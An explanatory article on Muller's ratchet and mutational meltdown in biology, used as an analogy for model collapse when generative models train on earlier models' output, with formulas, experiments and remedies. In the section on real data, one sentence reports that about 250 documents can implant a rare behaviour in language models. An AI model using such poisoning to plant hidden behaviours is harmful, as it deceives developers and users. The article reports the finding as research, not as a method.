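# Muller's ratchet as an analogy for model collapse and self-copying AI

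## Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown in biology

Muller's ratchet is the irreversible accumulation of harmful mutations in a finite population that reproduces without recombination. The geneticist Hermann Muller described it in 1964 as a disadvantage of asexual reproduction, and biologists still use it as a standard model of why sex persists. Writers on AI have borrowed it as an analogy for model collapse, in which generative models degrade over generations of training on earlier models' output. Small language models that copy themselves have shown a related process, mutational meltdown. How well either comparison holds depends on the conditions the biological process requires.

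A mutation is a change in the genome that a parent passes to its offspring. Most mutations that have any effect lower fitness, which is an individual's success at surviving and reproducing. Selection is the tendency of fitter individuals to leave more descendants. Genetic drift is random change in the frequency of variants, which occurs because each generation is a finite sample of the last. If three individuals in a thousand carry a variant and all three happen to leave no offspring, the variant disappears even if it is beneficial. In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of drift, each generation is drawn at random from the previous one. Recombination is the mixing of genetic material from different parents or genomes in one descendant, usually through sex.

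### One click of the ratchet

Muller had argued in 1932 that recombination helps a population because it brings together favourable mutations that arose in different individuals. The 1964 paper added that, for harmful mutations, "an asexual population incorporates a kind of ratchet mechanism" in which no line can ever carry fewer than the lines with the fewest carry now. Joseph Felsenstein named the idea in 1974, in a paper that tried to settle a dispute between theorists who had found an advantage to recombination in models of finite populations and those who had found none in models of infinite populations.

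As a clone descended from one asexual founder grows, mutations accumulate unevenly, so some individuals carry none while others carry one or two, or even ten. The individuals with the fewest mutations form the least-loaded class, which may have only a handful of members. *The Ratchet and the Red Queen* (Lively, 2024) describes two ways this class can vanish. Its members may all die by chance, as in a flood, or their offspring may all acquire at least one new mutation. Either loss is a click of the ratchet, and the class with the next-fewest mutations becomes the least loaded. Because offspring inherit all of their parent's mutations, the lost class can return only through back mutation, the exact reversal of an earlier mutation, which is very rare.

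Drift can eliminate the most-loaded class as well as the least-loaded one, as Lively's students tend to object. But ordinary mutation soon refills the most-loaded class from the class with the next-highest load, while the least-loaded class has no such supply of replacements.

Recombination can restore the class of genomes with the fewest mutations after it has been lost. Suppose no mutation-free genome is left, but one genome carries a harmful mutation only near its left end and another carries a different one only near its right end. A parent that has both can make an egg or sperm cell that combines the right half of the first with the left half of the second and so carries neither mutation. This requires an intact copy of each gene somewhere in the population. Once a mutation has spread to every individual, recombination cannot remove it. Felsenstein (1988), in *Sex and the Evolution of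 Recombination*, explains why the argument needs a finite population. In an infinite population, every combination of genes would already exist, including the mutation-free one, so recombination would have nothing to restore.

The ratchet therefore depends on a finite population, no recombination, mostly harmful mutations, and rare back mutation. Drift eliminates the fittest class, and the class that replaces it is worse because it carries more harmful mutations. The damage lasts because, without recombination, the lost class can return only through rare back mutation. Drift also constantly removes neutral variants, which reduces the population's variety but not its fitness.

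### How large the best class is

Whether chance can empty the best class depends on its size, which the mathematician John Haigh (1978), in *The accumulation of deleterious genes in a population*, worked out. Let N be the number of individuals, U the average number of new harmful mutations in each offspring, and s the proportion by which each mutation cuts fitness, so that an individual with k mutations has fitness (1 − s)^k. Every generation mutation adds U to the average load. Selection removes roughly s times the variance of the load, because it can only act on differences between individuals. If the loads follow a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, and gain and loss balance when the mean is U/s. Such a distribution puts a fraction exp(−U/s) of the population in the class with no mutations, which gives

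n₀ = N·exp(−U/s)

for the number of individuals in the best class. After a click the whole distribution moves up by one mutation and keeps its shape, so the same formula applies to the new best class.

If U = 0.1, or about one new harmful mutation per ten offspring, and s = 0.02, the average individual carries five harmful mutations and about one in 148 carries none. The best class, made up of individuals with no harmful mutations, then has about 7 members in a population of 1,000, 67 in a population of 10,000, and 6,700 in a population of a million.

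The exponent matters more than N. Doubling U to 0.2 leaves about five individuals in the best class of a population of 100,000. Haigh simulated that case, and Lively reports that the ratchet clicked four times in 400 generations.

### How often the ratchet clicks

A small best class can still last a long time because selection tends to restore it. When the class shrinks by chance, the population's mean load, m, tends to rise, so members of the best class face weaker competitors and leave relatively more offspring. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (Heinzel, Pfaffelhuber and Wakolbinger, 2026) gives the best class an average growth rate of s·m − U per generation, which is zero at the balance point m = U/s and positive above it.

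The pull is slow, though. It works over roughly 1/s generations, or 50 in the example, and drift acts throughout. By a rough calculation, random sampling changes the size of a class of n individuals by about √n in one generation, and so by about √(50n) in fifty. For the class of 7, that is 18, far more than the class itself, so selection acts too late. For the class of 67, it is 58, nearly the whole class, which could be lost or survive. For the class of 6,700, it is about 580, less than a tenth of the class, and selection corrects the change long before it becomes dangerous.

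Heinzel and colleagues arrive at the same comparison by a much more careful route. Their results suggest that clicks become rare once N·s·exp(−U/s) is large. An older rule of thumb, which Igelbrink, González Casanova and colleagues (2023), in *Muller's ratchet in a near-critical regime*, take up again, uses the quantity γ = U/(s·ln(NU)). For γ between ½ and 1, the wait between clicks, in generations, is of the same order as the size of the best class. Below ½ the wait grows exponentially. Both measures put the three populations of the example in different situations:

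| Population N | Best class | N·s·exp(−U/s) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 67 | 1.3 | 0.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,700 | 135 | 0.43 |

The smallest population clicks too fast for the rule to apply. The largest would take exponentially long to click, although its members mutate at the same rate. These estimates are orders of magnitude, and the constants can be large. Heinzel and colleagues simulated a population of 10,000 with U = 0.04 and s = 0.01, which gives a best class of about 180 individuals. Within 2,000 generations, the ratchet had clicked at least once in 942 of their 1,000 runs.

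Much of this remains unproved, although the model dates from the 1970s. Mathematicians have proved that the ratchet clicks in finite time in any finite population. Heinzel and colleagues write that a formula for the long-run rate "seems out of reach", and they know of no proof that a steady long-run rate exists. Their theorem approximates the mean load and the expected size of the best class in a large population over a fixed stretch of time. To derive click rates from it, they need an assumption that they could not verify, though their simulations agree with it. Igelbrink and colleagues prove their theorem for a variant with "tournament" selection, in which the fitter of two individuals has the same advantage however large the difference in load. This gives strong evidence for the same switch from moderate to exponentially long waits. In *Existence, uniqueness and moment bounds for a spatial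 model of Muller's ratchet*, De Oliveira Madeira, Ortgiese and Penington (2026) spread the population over a line of habitats and show that the model is well defined even with infinitely many individuals. It is still unclear whether harmful mutations accumulate in spatially structured populations, and they describe the biological data as inconclusive.

### Mutational meltdown and the error threshold

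Haigh's model keeps the population size N fixed no matter how unfit the individuals become. Michael Lynch, Reinhard Bürger, D. Butcher and Wilfried Gabriel dropped that assumption in *The mutational meltdown in asexual populations* (1993). In their model, each adult produces R offspring, mutations reduce an offspring's chance of surviving, and the habitat has room for a limited number of adults.

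A population that starts without mutations gathers them quickly, since selection has little variation to act on yet. As the load approaches its balance, a long steady phase begins. The ratchet clicks at a roughly constant rate and average survival drifts down, but the number of adults stays the same because more young still survive than there are places for. The last phase begins when average survival falls below 1/R. Parents no longer replace themselves, so the population shrinks. Drift is stronger in a smaller population, so harmful mutations accumulate faster and the population shrinks further until it dies out. This feedback is the mutational meltdown, and it is short compared with the steady phase. With ten offspring per parent and the values of U and s from the example, average survival reaches the 1/R threshold after about 110 clicks.

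In Lively's simulations with Steve Howard, a new clone drove its sexual competitors extinct in fewer than 50 generations, then died out from its own mutations after about 500. Because the ratchet acted far too slowly to save the sexual population, Lively doubts that it can explain the persistence of sex by itself. Researchers also disagree about what drives the final decline. Mawass and colleagues argued in 2026 that small populations decline more because they lack new beneficial mutations than because harmful ones accumulate.

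People often confuse meltdown with the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 and which needs no small population. Suppose the best genome reproduces σ times as fast as the average of all the others. Let Q be its copy fidelity, the fraction of its offspring that are exact copies. The best genome holds its place only if

σ·Q > 1.

If the genome has L letters and each is miscopied with probability μ, then Q = (1 − μ)^L, and the condition becomes approximately μ < ln(σ)/L. With a tenfold advantage and 10,000 letters, the limit is about 0.00023 errors per letter. Above that limit, the best genome makes too few accurate copies of itself, and mutants outgrow it even in a population of billions.

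Eigen's condition does not depend on population size, N, so it applies even to an infinite population. In Haigh's model, the ratchet never clicks in an infinite population, however high the mutation rate U is. The best class shrinks to a very small fraction of the population and stays at that size. The models differ because they make different assumptions about mutants. In Haigh's, each additional mutation lowers fitness further, so a higher mutation rate also lowers the fitness of the mutants competing with the best class. In Eigen's simplest case, all mutants are equally fit, so further mutations do not make them weaker competitors.

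### Laboratory tests

The easiest way to make the ratchet click in a laboratory is to keep the population size, N, very small. Lin Chao did this with φ6, an RNA virus that infects bacteria, in *Fitness of RNA virus decreased by Muller's ratchet* (1990). Chao passed 20 separate lineages through 40 rounds of growth, starting each round from a single virus. Average fitness fell by 22 percent relative to the ancestor.

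RNA viruses mutate unusually fast, so Dan Andersson and Diarmaid Hughes tested the ratchet in a bacterium with a more ordinary mutation rate. In *Muller's ratchet decreases fitness of a DNA-based microbe* (1996), they grew 444 lineages of *Salmonella* under strong drift for about 1,700 generations. About 1 percent of the lineages ended with clearly slower growth. The ratchet therefore operates in a DNA-based organism too, but so slowly that it took hundreds of lineages to detect.

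Both experiments support the theory's assumptions better than its predictions about rates. When one individual founds each new colony, selection between individuals hardly operates, and nearly any nonlethal mutation can persist. The results show that under those conditions harmful mutations outnumber helpful ones and repairs come too slowly to keep up, but they don't show how often the ratchet would click in a population of a million.

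One kind of repair is compensatory mutation, a second change elsewhere in the genome that offsets the harm of the first without reversing it. There are usually many more ways to compensate for a mutation than to undo it, so compensation happens more readily than back mutation. Christina Burch and Chao saw it in φ6 in 1999. They let a harmful mutation spread through a whole population by drift, then grew the damaged virus in larger populations, where it usually regained fitness in several small steps. The recovered virus had not returned to its original genome.

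### A clone that has outlived its forecast

The Amazon molly (*Poecilia formosa*) is an all-female fish that clones itself. All living Amazon mollies descend from a single cross between two other species at least 100,000 years ago. In *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, Loewe and Lamatsch (2008) applied a simple model of the ratchet to the fish. Such models predicted that the species would survive for less than 10,000 years.

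Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species*, looked for the decay that Muller's ratchet predicts. They assembled the two halves of the molly's genome separately, one from each founding species, and compared them with genomes from those species, which still reproduce sexually. The clone has accumulated mutations faster than its sexual relatives, so a low mutation rate cannot explain its survival. But its ratio of protein-altering mutations to silent ones is no higher than in the sexual fish, so by that measure its genome has hardly decayed.

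Their explanation is gene conversion. When DNA breaks, the cell sometimes repairs it by copying the matching stretch from the other half of the genome over the broken one. This removes a harmful mutation if the broken stretch carried it, but leaves the fish with two copies if the template did. In an interview for Refractor's *This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself*, Ricemeyer said that the process "happens randomly and can make things worse or better". Some descendants therefore have fewer mutations than their mother, which Muller's argument rules out for a clone, and selection can then favour them.

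Traces of gene conversion cover an average of 6.26 percent of an individual's genome, and 20.4 percent of the genome shows them in at least one of the 19 fish. Among 195,406 conversions at the site of a recent mutation, 178,605 restored the ancestral version and 16,801 spread the new one, a ratio of 10.6 to 1. Mutations that disable a protein were the most likely to have disappeared, followed by those that only alter one. Selection among the converted lineages explains this pattern much more naturally than a bias in the repair machinery. Such a bias might account for the ratio alone, but it is hard to see how a repair enzyme could distinguish mutations by their effect on proteins.

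Gene conversion is a form of recombination, and Muller's ratchet assumes there is none, so the molly is not a counterexample to the theory. Ricemeyer and colleagues leave open whether other ancient clones have survived in the same way. Gene conversion needs an intact second copy of the gene in the same animal, so it cannot repair the genes of a clone with only one copy of its genome.

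## How model collapse resembles the ratchet, and where it differs

A generative model trained only on an earlier model's output has a single parent, like a clone, and no other source for anything that parent failed to pass on. Over generations, these losses add up to model collapse. In the simplest case, the process is mathematically identical to genetic drift. It resembles Muller's ratchet less closely, because the ratchet also involves harmful mutation and selection.

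### The experiment behind the term

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) provides the founding result and distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the data, or its rare events. In late collapse, its output converges on something that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety.

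"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" traces collapse to three sources of error. Statistical approximation error, the main one, arises because each model learns from a finite sample, which may miss rare events. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

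For their language-model experiment, they fine-tuned (trained further) OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words and word fragments) and had the tuned model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The output formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next generation. They continued to generation 9 and ran the series five times.

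Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On real text, OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real data. When later generations trained on generated text alone, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to as much as 62. That is still far below 115, so those models had learned a good part of the task. When a random tenth of the original data stayed in every training set, the degradation was minor.

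Later generations produced more of the sequences that the original model rated as likely, but also some that it would never have generated. Prompted with a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 wrote garbled sentences about Revival architecture, while generation 9 wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Chance loss of rare content could explain the first change but not the second, which Shumailov and colleagues attribute to errors that build up from model to model. Even the first change doesn't measure chance loss alone, because the models generated text by beam search. This method looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it favours common phrasing however large the sample is.

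Shumailov and colleagues call the defects irreversible, but they don't mention genetic drift or Muller's ratchet in the article. Other researchers made both comparisons.

### Retraining as genetic drift

The simplest possible learner draws n items at random from its parent's output and copies the proportion of each kind of item in that sample. This is the Wright–Fisher model, with the n training samples as the individuals and each kind of item, such as a word or a fact, as a genetic variant. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves the equivalence for words drawn independently. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, uses the same model as a baseline for measuring real networks.

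If pᵢ is the frequency of item i, a standard measure of diversity is

H = 1 − Σpᵢ²

which is the probability that two items drawn at random from the distribution differ. To see how H changes in one generation, draw two items from the child's distribution. With probability 1/n, both draws land on the same training sample, so they must match. Otherwise they go back to two independent draws from the parent, which differ with probability H. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, a fraction 1 − 1/n of the diversity, and after t generations the expected value is

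H₀·(1 − 1/n)^t.

Suppose n = 1,000, and one item makes up a thousandth of the parent's output. The child's training set contains one copy of it on average, but the probability that it contains none is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 0.37. In the same generation, H falls by only 0.1 percent. H depends almost entirely on the common items, and an item with a frequency of 0.001 adds a millionth to the sum Σpᵢ². A model can therefore lose hundreds of rare items while its overall diversity barely changes, which makes early collapse easy to miss.

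How long an item lasts depends on how many copies it starts with. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that a rare item with c copies in the original data is still present after k generations with a probability close to 1 − exp(−c·g), where g is a number between 1/k and 3/k. They give a rule for computing g exactly. For n = 1,000 it leads to these approximate figures, with the decline in H for comparison:

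| | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item with 1 copy survives | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| Chance that an item with 10 copies survives | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| Chance that an item with 100 copies survives | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |
| Share of H that remains | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

The time it takes to forget an item is roughly proportional to its original count. Suresh and colleagues find something similar for data that follow a bell curve, whose spread shrinks towards zero over a number of generations proportional to the sample size. They conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large and the learner is close to ideal.

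The loss is much faster for the rarest content, as Riis found by running the loop on real prose. Riis fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle and to texts by Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. The model then generated a replacement text, and Riis fitted a new model to that. After twelve rounds, 47 percent of Doyle's distinct words survived, 45 percent of Austen's and 41 percent of Darwin's. Only 16 to 21 percent of three-word sequences survived, because all three words must survive and recur in the same order. When Riis replaced only a quarter of the text in each round, over 80 percent of the words survived the twelve rounds. In the simple word-by-word model, however, partial replacement only delays the loss. A word that initially fills k of the M places in a text eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/M, whatever fraction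 is replaced each round.

Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves under idealised assumptions that in a closed loop, all the probability eventually concentrates on a single outcome. With plain resampling, this takes a finite number of generations. The proof no longer applies if an outside source contributes any samples.

### What the ratchet has and resampling lacks

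Muller's ratchet and a closed loop lose things in the same way. A class disappears when none of its last members leaves a copy in the next generation, and nothing that remains can rebuild it. The population has no recombination, and the loop has no real data. Resampling is even stricter than biology on this point, because an item whose frequency reaches zero stays there, whereas a back mutation can occasionally restore a lost class. The other features of the two processes differ:

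| | Muller's ratchet | Resampling in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Organisms | Training samples |
| What disappears | The class with the fewest harmful mutations | Any item that becomes rare |
| What depletes it | Mutation and drift | Drift |
| What replenishes it | Selection | Nothing, except by chance |
| Final state | None while the population lasts, as the load keeps rising | A single item |

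In the ratchet, selection tends to return the best class to the size given by Haigh's formula. An item under resampling has no such size, because its expected frequency in the next generation equals its present frequency. If it drops by chance from ten copies to six, it has no tendency to return to ten.

Population size therefore affects the two processes differently. In the earlier example, a population of a million had about 6,700 individuals in its best class, and selection was strong enough to make the wait for a click exponentially long. Selection does not protect an item with 6,700 copies among a million training samples. By the formula of Suresh and colleagues, the item has about even odds of disappearing within 19,000 generations, and this time grows only in proportion to the number of copies.

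The ratchet also removes the best class by definition, while resampling removes whatever is rare, good or bad. Riis showed this by adding uncommon spelling variants to Austen's text and running the same loop. The variants declined and the standard spellings became more common, but Austen's rare words disappeared too. Collapse does damage because much of the rare content in real data is true or useful. Plain resampling has no counterpart to fitness that would make one item better than another.

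### Can a learner's errors act as mutations?

Real networks do more than copy frequencies, and their errors might supply the mutation that plain resampling lacks. A harmful mutation can arise in any generation, but Shumailov and colleagues point out that expressivity error, if it is the only kind present, can occur only in the first. For example, once a single bell curve has replaced data with two peaks, the next model can fit that curve perfectly. Errors that the training procedure introduces in every generation are therefore better candidates.

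Gilestro measured such errors by running several kinds of network through the generational loop and comparing them with exact resampling. Two sequence-generating networks, one recurrent and one feedforward, smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than expected from drift, but spurious items persisted in their output. An image generator sharpened the distribution by concentrating probability on the most common kinds of image, and it collapsed faster than expected from drift.

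The image generator was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and produces new images from such codes. Gilestro trained it on thirty kinds of handwritten digits, the ten digits in three stroke thicknesses, then trained each new copy only on images generated by the previous copy. Within fifteen generations, the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. Sampling alone would be far too slow to do this unless the training set were very small. With 1,000 images per generation, drift would reduce H by about 1.5 percent in that time. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also reports, based on a statistical analysis, that biased estimation speeds up collapse.

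Smoothing is closer to mutation than sharpening is, and Gilestro reproduces it in the simple model by adding a mutation rate. But its effect on diversity is the opposite of what the ratchet would suggest. A smoothing network gives some probability to items missing from its training data, so it can bring back an item that its parent lost, much as a back mutation would. It can also keep every item while getting the proportions badly wrong, so counting the surviving items overstates how well it preserves the original distribution. Sharpening is more like selection that favours whatever is already common.

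In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which selection itself drives the decline. They repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own images. The setting with the largest effect was the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text prompt steers the image. High guidance led to saturated colours and repetitive patterns, while low guidance led to blur.

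They modelled the results as if a breeder were selecting images by their level of fine detail. At a high setting, the images changed as if only the most detailed 5 percent became parents, and at a low setting as if only the least detailed 30 percent did. In this model, the average image moves steadily in one direction while the variation among images stabilises. Selection opposes the decline in Muller's ratchet, but it causes the decline here because it favours a level of detail rather than closeness to the original images.

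A ratchet needs a best class that selection maintains, so an error that recurs in every generation and usually does harm would not be enough to produce one. If each model counts as an individual, a chain in which each model trains a single successor is a population of one. There is no better sibling for selection to favour, so any error a successor learns can pass straight to the next model. This chain is more like Lin Chao's virus experiment, in which a single virus founded each round of growth, than a large population that occasionally loses its best class. Recurring errors can also accumulate when the training sample is unlimited and there is no drift, whereas Haigh's ratchet never clicks in an infinite population.

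The jackrabbit text from generation 9 fits accumulating error better than drift. The experiment does not show how much each process contributed, because sampling, beam search and training errors all acted together.

### Who drew which comparison

The comparison with drift has several independent origins. Gilestro traces it to James Crutchfield and Sean Whalen, who in 2012 described drift in chains of learners, each learning from the one before. Yoon and colleagues, in a paper first posted in 2024, interpret the loss of words in self-trained language models as Wright–Fisher drift. They treat images differently, because an image generator works in a nearly continuous space where no output is completely lost. Riis added the exact theorem for words in April 2026.

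Gilestro extends the comparison to Muller's ratchet, counting a click each time a loss reaches every member of a population that never recombines. The supporting simulation reproduces the ratchet's irreversibility, because a population that adopts its own collapsed output as its standard never recovers the items it has lost. However, Gilestro grants in a table comparing biology and AI that "the mutational mechanism of the ratchet is not modelled", so the evidence supports the analogy only for how losses become permanent, not for what causes them.

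Losses in model collapse are not always permanent, since smoothing can restore lost items and an outside source can supply them again. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes recovery after collapse as "nearly impossible", which is fair for a closed loop of exact copiers but too strong as a general rule.

A more popular comparison is with inbreeding. The academic Jathan Sadowski coined the term "Habsburg AI" in February 2023, after the royal family known for marrying relatives. He meant a system trained so heavily on other models' output that it becomes "an inbred mutant" (Making Science Public, *‘Habsburg AI’*, 2026). In 2024, he told the news agency AFP that the term had "aged very well" (Boyle, *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*, 2024).

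Inbreeding, or mating between relatives, differs from Muller's ratchet because it requires sex, while the ratchet requires an absence of recombination. Related parents often carry the same harmful variant of a gene, and their offspring may inherit two copies of it. Many such variants do little damage alongside a working copy, so inbreeding mostly exposes the effects of variants the family already carried. Mating with an unrelated partner usually supplies a working copy and hides those effects again. In a closed loop of models, by contrast, no copy of the missing content remains.

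## What halts the loss in populations and in models

Immigration, stored ancestors, recombination and selection can all slow or stop the decay of a finite population. Gilestro pairs them with steps AI developers can take: adding real data, keeping old data or old models, merging models, and checking generated data before training on it. If model collapse works like its biological counterpart, each remedy should work for the same reason in both. This is nearly true of adding real data but mostly untrue of merging models.

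### Real data as immigration

Immigrants can bring back variants that a small population has lost. In Gilestro's version of the resampling model, each child trains on n samples of its parent's output plus m real samples from the original source, and copies the proportions in the combined set. Diversity then settles above zero. Gilestro's formula for this level follows from the same two-draw argument that gives the decay of H in a closed loop.

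Draw two items from the child's distribution. Each draw lands on one of the n + m training samples, which leaves four cases:

- Both draws land on the same sample, so the items match.
- They land on two different inherited samples, with probability n(n−1)/(n+m)². The items then differ with probability H, the parent's diversity.
- They land on two different real samples, with probability m(m−1)/(n+m)². The items differ with probability H*, the diversity of the source.
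- One lands on an inherited sample and the other on a real one, with probability 2nm/(n+m)². Once the lineage has settled, its average frequencies equal the source's, so on average these items also differ with probability H*.

Diversity stops changing when

H = [n(n−1)·H + (m(m−1) + 2nm)·H*] / (n+m)²

and solving for H gives

H = H*·m(2n+m−1)/(n+2nm+m²).

When n is much larger than m, this is close to H*·2m/(2m+1), which does not depend on n. One real sample per generation keeps about two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95 percent, whether the model inherits a thousand samples or a million. A larger inherited sample dilutes the real data, but it weakens drift in the same proportion. Conservation biologists use a rule of thumb of one migrant per generation for the same reason.

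The same cancellation underlies a result in *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) that made the news in 2026. The paper covers exponential families, a broad class of simple statistical models. When these models are fitted in the standard way only to their own output, they lose variety until they can represent only a few possibilities. Adding one outside data point in every retraining round can prevent this, even if the number of generated samples grows without limit. For a single yes-or-no variable, the paper's formula gives the same retained diversity as Gilestro's, 2m/(2m+1).

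*Physical Review Letters* published the work in 2026, according to Foffano's news item *Lost in Retraining*, which has the same title as the paper. King's College London said in a press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". The paper's claim is more limited, because whether outside data help, and how much, depends on the model and on where the data come from. The team has yet to test the idea on large neural networks.

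### What a small dose of real data leaves out

Keeping 95 percent of H is much easier than keeping 95 percent of the items, because rare items barely affect H. An item of frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability

1 − exp(−mp).

With ten real samples per generation, an item that makes up a thousandth of the source appears about once in a hundred generations. For an item with frequency p, drawing 1/p real samples gives only about a 63 percent chance that it appears in a given generation, so a developer needs ten thousand real samples per generation to reach that chance for an item with a frequency of one in ten thousand. This is a lower bound on the number needed to keep the item, since a single copy can still be lost when the next model draws its sample.

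How real data is distributed across topics also affects how much is lost. Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and compared two ways of allocating the same amount of real data. Concentrating it on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading it over all ten preserved 7 percent.

The rule that only the number of real samples matters also assumes that the learner copies exactly. Suppose each retraining shifts the output by a fixed amount b, as a network that sharpens its distribution might, and a share g of real data undoes a fraction g of the accumulated shift. The shift then settles at b/g. Ten real samples in a training set of 200 hold it at 20b, but ten in two million would let it grow to 200,000b, or to the output's limit if that is smaller. A larger sample weakens drift but does not reduce this bias, so the share of real data matters as well as the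 number of real samples.

Gilestro's claim that ten real examples keep 95 percent of the variety in a training set of any size can therefore be relied on only for the idealised learner. The image generator that collapsed from thirty kinds of digit to one needed about 10 percent real data to keep all thirty, roughly twice the share that the simulation needed to keep 95 percent of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to sharpening. Still, some evidence from real networks suggests that the number of examples can matter more than their share. About 250 documents can implant a rare behaviour in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest are trained on some twenty times more text than the smallest.

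In Gilestro's simulation of irreversible loss, no amount of real data restores the lost items. The "real" samples are drawn from the reference distribution, which the population has replaced with its own collapsed output, so they would lack the lost items too. The simulation therefore only seems to contradict the points above, and is best read as a warning about mistaking model output for real data.

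### Stored ancestors and kept data

Some plants leave dormant seeds in the soil, so later generations can breed with plants grown from old seed. A developer can do something similar by keeping old training data. Shumailov and colleagues mostly discarded the data at each generation, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, added each model's output to all the earlier data, including the original real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) reports that the error then stayed bounded however many generations followed, and experiments with language models and image generators gave the same result.

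Accumulating data limits the error, as the task of estimating an average shows. Suppose each generation adds n samples and the first model's squared error is 1/n. If every model learns only from its predecessor's output, each generation adds another 1/n, and the error grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the k-th batch is only 1/k of the pool, so its random error moves the estimate by 1/k as much and adds only 1/k² times 1/n. The total error is then 1/n times the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

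Newly collected real data can bring the error down further. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, analyse accumulation when each new batch mixes real and generated samples and nobody can tell them apart. For data that follow a bell curve, they prove that any fixed share of real samples eventually brings the estimate to the truth. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. The table gives approximate squared errors, as multiples of the first model's:

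| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everything so far, new data all generated | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| Everything so far, new data 10% real | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Everything so far, new data all real | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With 10 percent real data, the error falls so slowly that halving it eventually takes about 32 times as many generations. Turgeman and Tirer find that the error falls at the best possible rate only when less than half of each new batch is generated. They take this as a reason to keep working on detecting generated data, even though collapse can be avoided without it.

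Whether the second row counts as collapse depends on the definition, because the error stays bounded but does not go to zero over the generations. It is not collapse for Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who require the error to grow without limit, but it is for Turgeman and Tirer, who require the error to go to zero for a model to avoid collapse. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2024) confirmed that accumulation keeps models stable. They also tested a version closer to a real computing budget, in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated pool, and found that performance declined slowly.

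*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) sets a stricter standard: as its training set grows, a model should keep approaching the performance it would have had on real data alone. The paper shows that even a small fixed share of synthetic data, such as 1 percent, can prevent this. If 1 percent of the samples come from a source whose average is off by d, the pooled average stays off by 0.01d however many samples there are. This is compatible with Turgeman and Tirer's theorem because their generated data come from the current model, whose error shrinks as real data arrive, while the flaw in the synthetic data in *Strong Model Collapse* stays the same.

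He and colleagues make a more basic objection to accumulation without new real data. All the generated samples derive from the original batch, so they cannot contain more information about the world than it did. When fresh real data are added, the previous model carries information from earlier batches that the newest batch lacks. If each generation gets equal amounts of new real data and generated data, the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. When estimating an average, this weight reduces the squared error to about 0.62 times that from the newest real batch alone. Applying the weight requires knowing which samples are real.

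Drift is also weaker in a growing population, and the equivalent in training is to generate more data each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* shows that in a closed loop, the squared error of an estimated average is the sum of 1/n over all generations, where n is the sample size. That sum stays finite if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the generation number. Doubling the sample size each generation limits the error to twice the first model's, but the tenth synthetic dataset must then be 1,024 times as large as the original. A biased learner needs even faster growth.

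### Recombination and merging

The counterpart of recombination is merging models, usually by averaging their weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Gilestro trained three specialists from one small language model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then merged them. The merged model scored 0.65 overall, against 0.59 for the best specialist, and only merged models were competent at all three tasks. The gain was clearest for a method that drops the parents' conflicting changes. Plain averaging scored higher in four of five runs.

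That advantage disappeared on harder tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, the average and the best specialist both scored 0.41. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one raised the score to 0.50.

Repeated merging did much worse. Gilestro started three lineages from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and had each learn one new skill per generation for six generations, from public datasets covering such things as science questions and reading comprehension. The training data also included 150 examples of old skills beside the 300 new ones. The final scores over all six skills were:

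| Merging rule | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.79 |
| Merge every generation with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Merge every generation with another current lineage | 0.27 |

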